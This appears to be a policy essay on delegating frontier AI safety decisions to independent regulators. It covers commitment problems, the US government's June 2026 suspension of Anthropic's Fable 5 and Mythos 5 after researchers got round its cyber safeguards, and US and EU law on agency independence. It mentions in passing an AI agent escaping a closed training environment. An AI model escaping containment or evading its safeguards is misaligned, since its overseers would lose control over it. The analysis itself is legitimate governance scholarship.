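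When a model fails a safety test, the developer has already built it, customers are waiting and a foreign rival may be about to release something similar, so the government will be tempted to approve it. A developer who expects this, and puts the chance of a refusal at 5 per cent, will skip the safeguards. If a board with a reputation for refusing approval decides instead, the developer might put the chance at 50 per cent and adopt the safeguards, and the board would then seldom have to refuse.

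Governments may also be tempted to regulate too strictly. After a frightening accident, a government that had promised developers stable rules might ban safe models along with dangerous ones. Investors who expect that will put less money into useful AI, much as Majone's water company builds fewer pipes when it expects politicians to hold down its prices.

This reasoning assumes a government that has chosen to be careful and fears it will weaken later. The US government in 2026 had not made that choice, so it had no promise to protect. The companies' case for limits rests on a different problem: the first developer to act cautiously loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment, "at a real competitive cost". In November, Anthropic delayed training its next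 model by six weeks. An ordinary law that binds every developer equally would deal with this problem within one country, but no national board, however independent, can deal with it between countries.

### Tools, and the people they hurt

Blocking a model's release works fairly well against misuse by outsiders, because it keeps them from getting access. It does less about dangers inside the company, where developers may run their most capable systems without ever releasing them. Ordering a released model withdrawn works if it runs only on the developer's computers. Once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone may have kept a copy, and an order can't recover every copy.

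Limits on training are the least proven tool. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compared AI models whose weights are public. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open models generally. Ivanov is not sure that this result carries over to the leading companies' closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

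All these orders depend on tests of what models can do, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned that such tests were "not on track for the role they are expected to play". Tucker's condition also requires experts outside the agency who can judge its work. AI safety has such experts in universities and nonprofits, but they often need a company's permission to see what they would have to judge.

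The condition about distribution distinguishes between AI safety decisions more sharply than the other conditions do. Refusing a single model mainly hurts its developer and the customers who wanted it, many of whom can use a competing model. Stopping all training above some limit could destroy a great deal of investment, change the military balance between countries and protect today's leading companies from newcomers. OpenAI describes AI development from commercial, national and human points of view, and skill at testing models doesn't qualify anyone to weigh these against each other. Tucker would also deny unelected officials any choice that materially shifts political power, which surely includes setting a limit on how far machines may surpass people.

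His last condition, that society can reward the body's leaders with esteem, may be hard to meet. If an AI official prevents a disaster by banning a useful product, people may remember only the ban, and AI companies can offer that official a far higher salary.

### Four regulators compared

The table compares the release of frontier models with three decisions that governments already delegate, to varying degrees.

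| | Monetary policy | Drug approval | Nuclear licensing | Frontier model release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Monthly inflation figures, with the full effect of a rate change after a year or two | Trials take years, and rare side effects may appear only after approval | Frequent reports of faults, but decades between severe accidents | Some faults appear within days, but a catastrophe may give no earlier sign |
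| Measurability | High: statisticians track the goal itself | High for common effects, low for rare ones | Moderate: engineers estimate risk from equipment failures | Moderate for particular abilities, low for overall risk |
| Reversibility | The bank can change rates at its next meeting, though lost jobs may not return | The regulator can withdraw the drug but not undo the harm | The regulator can close a plant, but contamination may last for decades | A developer can switch off a hosted model, but nobody can recall published weights |
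| Spread of costs | The whole economy, with the unemployed losing most | Patients with the disease and the manufacturer | People near the plant and electricity customers | Users and developers if the board refuses, possibly people worldwide if it approves wrongly |

Frontier model release resembles nuclear licensing much more than monetary policy, which weakens the common argument that an AI regulator should copy central banks. It also moves much faster than nuclear licensing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration takes about ten months for a standard review of a new drug. At the new rate, loss would fall as far in that time as it used to in nearly six years. Loss is a flawed measure,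 as Kaplan showed, but a regulator that needed ten months per model would mostly judge models their developers had already replaced.

### Can experts keep to the facts?

Christiano suggests insulating factual questions from majority opinion and leaving questions of value to politics, which is an appealing answer to many of these difficulties.

Suppose a model could cause an accident that would kill a million people. Some testers put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and others at 1 in 1,000. Multiplying each chance by a million gives 10 and 1,000 expected deaths, the average tolls if the same gamble were repeated many times. Suppose also that the legislature allows at most 100 expected deaths, which means a chance of at most 1 in 10,000.

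The testers disagree about evidence. They may differ over whether a novice could follow the model's instructions, or how often its safeguards would fail, and more experiments could help them agree. But setting the limit at 100 is a choice, and two people who would set it at 10 and at 1,000 may already agree on every fact about the model.

The division is less clear if the board must decide before the experiments are finished. The limit falls within the testers' range, so the answer depends on how the board treats its own uncertainty.

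| The board's rule | Expected deaths | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the lower estimate until somebody disproves it | 10 | Release |
| Give the two estimates equal weight | 505 | Refuse |
| Accept the higher estimate until somebody disproves it | 1,000 | Refuse |

If the board weighs the two estimates, it can approve the model only if it thinks the pessimistic testers have at most a 1 in 11 chance of being right. Test results can't determine which rule to use. That depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one, so the seemingly factual half of the work also requires a value judgment.

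The philosopher Richard Rudner made this point about science in general in 1953. He observed that people rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug is worse. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. A board could follow Jeffrey's advice by publishing the whole range, 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, and applying a rule the legislature had chosen. Its staff would still have to decide which accidents to study and when to stop testing, but they would have much less room to settle the question themselves.

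Full agreement on the evidence would not end the dispute either. Even if all the testers agreed that the risk was 1 in 10,000, some people would still think that small chance of losing a million people at once is worse than 100 separate deaths, as in the choice between Dahl's two nuclear strategies.

Regulators already make such choices, often without saying so. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) gives the example of the US Clean Air Act. Congress set the broad aims in public, but officials at the Environmental Protection Agency have to weigh health against economic cost, mostly out of public view. The paper proposes a system of AI agents that would represent the different groups a rule affects, recommend a decision, and record the facts and values behind it. If either changed, the regulator would reconsider the decision. Nobody has built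 such a system for regulation, but an AI safety board could keep that kind of record without one.

Companies now make many of the value choices about frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Moving that decision to a public board would take it away from people with a financial stake in it, but voters still wouldn't be making it.

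A legislature can set a limit on risk. Since 2017, Dutch law has set flood protection standards for each stretch of the country's main dikes. The aim is for nobody living behind them to face an annual risk of dying in a flood above 1 in 100,000 by 2050. Dutch engineers can draw on centuries of floods, so their estimates are much more reliable than any AI tester's. But this uncertainty about AI is a reason for legislators to choose the rule for uncertain cases as well as the limit. They should also say whether a developer must prove that its model is safe or the board must prove that it is dangerous.

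### What a board owes to citizens

Philosophers who write about AI and political legitimacy mostly deny that good results are enough to make governance legitimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that people often judge AI governance only by whether it prevents bad outcomes. Legitimate governance, they argue, also needs at least a democratic minimum, which much of the existing global governance of AI lacks. On their view, an AI board that prevented every accident could still lack the right to give orders. Authority can be delegated to such a board, but only through a decision in which the people it governs took part.

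Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that members of a political community must be able to tell whether those with power over them are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful therefore owe explanations to the whole community, not just to the person or company a decision affects. Lazar was writing mainly about the use of opaque computer systems to exercise power, but the same objection would apply to a board that withdrew an AI model on secret evidence. The board could tell the public which limit the model had exceeded, what kind of test had shown this and who had checked the result, without publishing instructions for a weapon. If it could not disclose even that much, citizens could not tell a justified order from a favour to a rival company.

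A related problem arises if the board itself relies on AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that delegation works because legislators can monitor a body, assess its performance and take its powers back. Rost argues that these checks would weaken together if a superintelligent AI did the governing, because they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. A board of humans would keep its legal powers, but it may need AI systems to test models that are too complex or too numerous for its staff. If neither the staff nor the legislature can check those systems' judgements, the board is independent of politicians only because it depends on software. Erman and Furendal likewise warn that handing certain kinds of decisions to AI systems would damage political legitimacy.

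### Which decisions to delegate

Read strictly, Tucker's conditions would rule out delegating almost every AI safety decision, but they would also rule out some of what central banks do. If the conditions are instead considerations to weigh, AI safety decisions divide as follows.

| Decision | Fit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a model has a particular dangerous ability | Good | The dispute is mostly about evidence, and outside experts can examine the methods |
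| Refusing to release a model that exceeds a limit set by law | Good | Developers will invest in safeguards if they expect the board to refuse |
| Withdrawing a model that many people use | Partial | The temptation to give in is strongest here, but the order may hurt millions of users |
| Halting one developer's training after a serious incident | Partial | A short halt allows an investigation, but tests of a half-trained model may reveal little |
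| Halting training across a whole industry | Poor | It shifts wealth and power, and rivals abroad may carry on |
| Setting the acceptable level of risk | Poor | It is a choice of values on which the public has not settled |

The two good fits depend on someone first making the choice in the last row. A board can't refuse a model for exceeding a legal limit if the law contains only a phrase such as "unreasonable risk". Many legislators would rather not vote for a number of acceptable deaths. They could ask the board to propose a limit and then vote on it, which would use the experts' knowledge and leave the choice with people voters can remove. If they reject every number, the board can still publish its findings about a model, but it lacks a mandate that would justify overruling a majority.

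## What happened when elected officials made the decision themselves?

In June 2026 the United States had no law limiting how much risk an AI model may pose, and no board to enforce such a limit. When officials came to think that a newly released model was dangerous, President Trump's administration itself ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. These decisions give some idea of what happens when AI safety is not insulated from politics.

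### Three days on the market

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a system that could find and exploit software weaknesses better than any earlier model. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations, for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use and had much stronger safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way round some of those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers' warning reached the government partly by chance. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June while talking to White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, adding that the cyber abilities of other companies' models also worried him. At least five other companies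 also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5.21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that Trump had personally authorised the action.

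The government restored access in stages. In late June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls.

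### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Other officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official thought the company's handling of the problem had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, also backed the action (*US Export Controls on Anthropic AI*, 2026).

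That trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 with access to Mythos, and that the additions included a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, adds that officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with it.

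In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the technique had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. It said that no developer could make a model impossible to trick, and that applying the same standard to everyone would therefore stop nearly all new releases. A source close to the company said Anthropic had also told the government about the launch several times without hearing an objection.

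After further tests, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that even much weaker models could do everything the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. It added that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Even so, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless requests more often.

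Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had a strong incentive to play down the flaw. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. A senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, according to We Got This Covered, an entertainment site. The dispute, though, was over how much the technique would help an attacker, and verifying that it works doesn't show that.

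### A fast decision

Less than two days passed between Jassy's call and the shutdown. If the flaw was as serious as officials feared, a month of consultation would have given attackers a month to use it. The order is also a counterexample to the claim that elected governments won't act against a product once it is on the market. They can also act faster than a specialist regulator. After the second 737 MAX crash, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration said on 12 March 2019 that he saw no basis for grounding the aircraft. Trump announced the grounding the next day, although the agency said new evidence had changed its view.

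Officials had less reason to be afraid to act in June 2026 than they might at another time. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, too short a time for many people to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. The administration was also already in a bitter dispute with the company.

Unelected officials could also act quickly. In March 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an independent agency, took over Silicon Valley Bank the day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Lutnick could act quickly because export law lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not have to. A legislature could give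 an insulated body the same power to act by letter.

### Reasons, evidence and appeal

Anthropic said that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only orally. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government did not publish the order, the reasons for it or its legal basis. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg published it four days later.

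The legal basis was questionable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, then barred foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only the model's answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the government's authority plausible on its face, but notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to this kind of remote access. The bill would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such access.

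Anthropic had no quick way to appeal to anyone independent. It could have sued, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the usual grounds for judicial review. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate, which a start-up with ten employees could not easily have done.

An unexplained order may also make companies less open. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI developers might now tell the government less about their models. That would make any regulator's job harder. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* criticises the administration for using its fastest and least accountable tool ten days after choosing a voluntary system for reviewing new models.

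### Did OpenAI get the same treatment?

Under that voluntary system, which Trump had ordered on 2 June, companies could show the government a powerful new model up to 30 days before release. Officials were still working out the details when two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. OpenAI agreed, and about 20 companies got access on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

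OpenAI sent officials the names of proposed customers, and the officials gave feedback. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not want this to become the "long-term default". According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The administration then cleared a general release, which Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) dates to 9 July.

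| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| Form of the decision | A licence requirement backed by penalties | A request that OpenAI described as voluntary |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | Talks before the launch |
| First users allowed | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US organisations (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved companies |
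| Wait for general access | 19 days from the shutdown | 13 days from the limited launch |

There are innocent explanations for the difference. OpenAI had not yet released its model, and it did what officials asked. An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the government first. GPT-5.6 was close to that level, so the request to OpenAI fits that rule.

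But earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the export controls. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the denial harder to believe when he welcomed the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

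Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Outsiders had no way to tell, because officials had published no standard for comparing the two companies. Ball called the result an "informal" licensing regime. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published a milder reading that officials had a real safety concern but used the wrong legal tool because it was the only one available.

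### How the public took it

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults about the dispute on 18 and 19 June, while Fable 5 was offline. Thirty per cent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14 per cent trusted Anthropic more, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough about the situation. In such disputes generally, 49 per cent thought the government should have the final say and 15 per cent thought AI companies should. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed on the general question, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), even though Trump led the government.

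Most respondents had lost nothing from the suspension, since only 9 per cent of those who had heard of any AI tool had used one of Anthropic's models in the previous month. Verasight didn't ask whether the suspension was right, but 81 per cent supported giving the federal government the power to block an AI system found to pose a risk. The order was therefore probably not unpopular, which makes it a poor test of how elected officials would behave if most voters wanted a dangerous model back.

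People did not side with the government against Anthropic on every issue. In February, ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) found that 47 per cent thought penalising the company in the Pentagon dispute was overreach, while 29 per cent thought it necessary for national security.

### Who could hold the officials to account?

Voters at least knew who was responsible. Trump approved the order and his cabinet carried it out, so anyone who objected could vote against his party in the November midterms. But voters had to use that same vote to express their views on prices, immigration and everything else, and Trump himself could not run for president again.

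Congress could ask more precise questions. At the July hearing, the Democrat Pramila Jayapal complained that enforcement was ad hoc, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had warned the White House. He insisted the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risk, and said more regulation did not necessarily mean more security. Legislators got a public defence of the decision five weeks after it took effect, but they saw little of the evidence. The head of an insulated body would normally have to appear before such a committee too.

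People abroad had no such recourse. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable, and several French politicians called for Europe to stop depending on American AI. Axios noted in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the order also conflicted with the administration's own programme for selling AI systems to allies. Elected governments are supposed to be good at balancing safety against trade and diplomacy, but the administration made this decision in a day, which left little time to do so.

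### Would an insulated board have done better?

Many of the faults in the June order arose because there was no proper procedure, and a legislature can impose one on a minister, as Germany does for merger decisions. An American law could likewise have required Lutnick to state his reasons, show the company his evidence and apply one standard to every developer. Anthropic asked for roughly this kind of law, saying the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It didn't say that the officials in charge must be independent of the president.

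Insulation would have helped more with the suspicion of a grudge. Officials the president could not fire would have been more believable when they said the Pentagon dispute had played no part, although the Supreme Court's 29 June rulings made that protection harder to provide. Such officials might still have been open to influence from the companies, including those that called the White House about a competitor's or partner's product.

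Nobody outside the government can say whether the order prevented an attack. If the flaw was as trivial as Anthropic says, the suspension achieved very little, and a careful board would have left Fable 5 on the market. If it was as grave as Sacks says, a board that took two weeks to check the evidence could have left the public exposed in the meantime. This was one order by one administration against a company it was already fighting, so it can't show how often elected officials would suspend a model needlessly or how often an insulated board would act too slowly. The later proposals for a permanent regulator have to allow for both mistakes.

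## Does the law still allow such a body to be shielded?

Until recently, Congress usually insulated a regulator by creating a board of about five members from both parties, with long, overlapping terms and protection from removal. Congress could still create an AI safety board like this, but since 29 June 2026 courts would almost certainly refuse to enforce the protection from removal. European judges have taken nearly the opposite view of some regulators, although the European Union's own AI regulator has no such protection.

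### The end of Humphrey's Executor

In March 2025 President Trump fired both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and said keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which had to follow *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 ruling that had protected an earlier commissioner. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

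The 1935 ruling rested on the idea that the commission exercised no executive power and only helped Congress and the courts. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, found this unbelievable. The commission writes rules with the force of law, decides cases against companies, and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars. He held that an agency that carries out a law against private parties exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone.

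Much of Roberts's opinion concerns what the founders thought in the 1780s, but he also made a democratic argument. Voters choose the president, who can answer to them for what officials do only if he can remove those he doesn't trust. James Madison called this a "chain of dependence" running from the lowest officer up to the president, who depends on the community. If a protected board withdrew a popular AI model, the president could say he had been unable to stop it, and voters would not know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Roberts also thought that making an agency independent mostly moves it from the president's influence to that of Congress, rather than taking it out of politics. He quoted a 2001 article that made this point by Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices.

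Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied for the dissenters that government needs stability and impartiality as well as accountability to the president, and that officials who can lose their jobs at any moment have a reason to please the president. She also argued on democratic grounds that elected Congresses and more than a dozen presidents had chosen since 1887 to create such agencies, and that six justices had now taken that choice away from their elected successors. She added that presidents already had plenty of influence. They often named an agency's chair and could use the budget to affect its policies, and the commission's priorities had shifted from one administration to the next.

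Roberts is concerned with who controls each decision, while Sotomayor is concerned with who may choose how the government makes decisions. Sotomayor's argument fits better with the case for delegation by a legislature that can later reverse it. Roberts's argument depends on voters being able to punish a president for a particular decision, which is difficult when they have only one vote to judge everything the president has done. Sotomayor admitted that neither she nor the majority could be certain whether the change would make government more responsive or more oppressive.

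Long terms and party balance now offer little protection either, because a president can fire every member from the other party. By the day of the ruling, the Federal Trade Commission had only two of its five seats filled.

### What the Court decided about the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court left Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, in office. Trump had tried to fire her in August 2025, after another official accused her of mortgage fraud. Two accounts of the ruling differ, and the opinion supports both. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a "separate narrow ruling" that the administration had not let Cook argue her case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that the Court held the governors' protection from removal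 constitutional.

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), an interim decision, the U.S. Supreme Court refused by five votes to four the government's request to suspend a lower court's order keeping Cook in her post while her lawsuit continued. The government had not shown that it was likely to win. The law gives Federal Reserve governors 14-year terms and allows the president to remove them "for cause". The Court held that when Congress wrote those words in 1913, they already implied that the official must receive notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump's social media post demanding that Cook resign did not provide either one.

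The majority also rejected the government's broader arguments. It held that courts may review whether a president had cause to dismiss a governor, that the cause must meet a "substantial threshold", and that courts may keep the governor in office during the lawsuit. Otherwise a president could use any past misstep as a pretext for dismissal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

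In response to a dissent by Justice Clarence Thomas, the majority held that Congress could protect Federal Reserve governors from dismissal, which the government had not disputed. Justice Amy Coney Barrett objected that the Court had settled a question neither side had briefed. The majority could have reached the same result by assuming the protection was valid, but it chose to remove the doubt. It did not decide whether Cook had committed fraud or whether fraud would be sufficient cause to dismiss her. Trump may try again if he gives her proper notice and a chance to respond.

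### Could an AI safety body claim the same exception?

Roberts based the Federal Reserve's exception on its descent from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Most of their directors answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted this private control so that the bank could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Roberts wrote that an even earlier Congress had realised it must "tie its own hands" over printing money.

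An AI safety board could also make this argument from credible commitment, but it would have no predecessor from the 1790s. Sotomayor asked why the principle should apply only to monetary policy, and Barrett asked whether history might justify other exceptions. The majority answered neither question. Sotomayor expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which is half a century old, to be among the dozens of agencies that lose their independence. If a regulator of nuclear reactors can't claim the exception, a new regulator of AI models is unlikely to succeed.

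The table applies the two rulings to four possible federal bodies.

| Body | Could Congress protect its members from dismissal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A board that makes AI safety rules and orders companies to withdraw models | Almost certainly not | It would carry out a law against private companies, as the Federal Trade Commission does |
| The Federal Reserve, with AI safety added to its duties | Doubtful | The Court said it was not approving new powers "attenuated from monetary policy" |
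| A tribunal that only decides cases about AI models | Unclear | The Court left open the status of specialised courts such as the Tax Court |
| An office that tests models and reports to Congress | Probably | The Court said that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work |

Even the Federal Reserve's position is not fully settled. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the rulings leave questions about how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors can be removed only for cause.

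A tribunal would hear a case only if officials under the president brought one. It could therefore protect a company from an unjustified order, but it could do nothing if the administration ignored a dangerous model.

The testing office has a precedent in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss them. A similar office could judge whether a model has a particular dangerous ability, which is among the decisions best suited to delegation. But Congress probably could not make the testing office's findings binding on the president. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court struck down a law under which the head of the Government Accountability Office determined budget cuts that the president had to carry out. A law that required the president to block any model that failed the office's tests would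 probably meet the same objection. The office could still publish its results and embarrass a president who ignored them.

These limits come from the federal constitution's rules about the president, so they do not stop a state from creating an independent AI regulator under its own constitution. Some reformers would instead give the work to private bodies.

### What protection is left?

Congress would take a risk if it protected an AI board's members from removal by the president and left the courts to decide whether that was constitutional. When the Supreme Court has found removal protection unconstitutional, it has usually struck down only that clause and left the agency with all its powers. After such a ruling, the president would control a powerful regulator that Congress had designed to be independent.

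Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, warned that the ruling had given presidents control of existing agencies' powers on a large scale. Congress may have given those agencies so much power only because it thought presidents could not control them. To take the power back, it would probably need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. Congress could reduce this danger for an AI safety board by writing into the law that the board's powers end if a court removes its protection.

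Other safeguards remain, but they are weaker. The Senate can reject a nominee who has no expertise or who owns shares in an AI company. Once it has confirmed someone good, it can't stop the president from firing that person.

Courts can also set aside decisions that lack evidence or honest reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court refused to let the Commerce Department add a citizenship question to the census, because the department's stated reason appeared contrived. If Congress applied the usual rules of judicial review to AI safety orders, a company could use them to challenge an order it thought was really a punishment. Courts give much less help to people who think an agency is too lax. Roberts repeated in *Slaughter* that the executive decides how aggressively to pursue those who break the law.

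Congress can give an agency its own source of money. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which it draws from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. But in February 2025 the bureau's acting head, whom Trump had chosen, declined to request the next payment. Independent funding protects an agency from Congress, but it does little if the president controls the person who requests the money.

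Presidents have also gained influence over agencies' staff and rules. Gorsuch pointed out that in 2026 the government removed the usual civil service protection against dismissal from tens of thousands more jobs, and that the White House now reviews the major rules of many agencies that used to be independent.

A precise statute may be the best protection left. A president who can fire an official for refusing to approve a model still can't repeal a law that forbids the approval. Precision also helps a law survive in court. Justice Gorsuch wants the Supreme Court to strike down more laws in which Congress leaves the main choices to an agency, and the Court already demands clear authorisation when an agency claims extraordinary powers. A law that told an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" from AI would be more vulnerable than one that set a limit on a specific danger.

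### Europe's demand for "complete independence"

The European Union's Court of Justice rejected a democratic objection similar to Roberts's in *Commission v Germany* (2010). An EU law required national data protection authorities to act with "complete independence", but German state governments supervised the authorities that oversaw private companies. Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies. It also argued that democracy required officials to take instructions from a government that answers to parliament.

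The Court of Justice replied that even the risk of political influence could make an authority anticipate what the government wanted. A state government might want to protect a company important to the local economy, or want access to personal data for its own purposes. The judges agreed that democracy is a principle of EU law, but said it does not require every public authority to take orders from ministers. Parliament can still define an authority's powers, help choose its leaders and require it to report regularly, while courts check that it obeys the law.

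The same court went further in *Commission v Hungary* (2014). Hungary had reorganised its data protection authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The judges held that this broke EU law, because an official who fears losing the job early may start doing what the government wants. In the United States, the Constitution now requires most agency heads to face that pressure.

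The European cases show that a court can accept a democratic need for accountability without giving elected politicians the power to dismiss or instruct regulators. They do not mean that every regulator must be independent, because the judges were enforcing a requirement that EU legislators had written, and most areas of regulation have weaker rules or none.

### How much discretion can an EU agency have?

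An EU agency for AI safety would face a different legal obstacle, concerning its powers rather than the protection of its leaders. The obstacle stems from a dispute over scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private-law bodies in Brussels run a scheme that charged steelmakers a levy to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged its bill.

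In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined powers that a court can check against objective criteria. It may not delegate wide discretion to make economic policy, because this would transfer the responsibility the treaty had given the institution.

The judges applied this more generously in 2014. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, could ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, and governments feared that this could make a crisis worse. Britain argued that the agency had too much discretion. The court disagreed, because the agency could act only if it found a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability that national authorities had not dealt with adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and a ban would lapse after three months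 unless the agency renewed it.

An EU agency could therefore probably be allowed to order the withdrawal of an AI model if the law listed what the agency had to find first. It could not be given a general power to decide how much risk Europeans should accept. This is close to the distinction between applying a limit and choosing it, although the judges reached it by different reasoning.

Where a decision needs more discretion, the EU sometimes has an expert body prepare it and a political institution approve it. The Single Resolution Board prepares such decisions for failing banks. In June 2017 it decided to have Banco Popular, a large Spanish bank, sold to a competitor, and the European Commission approved the decision within hours. An AI safety agency could work the same way, but its decisions would be only as independent as the Commission that had to approve them.

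### Who can order a model withdrawn in Europe?

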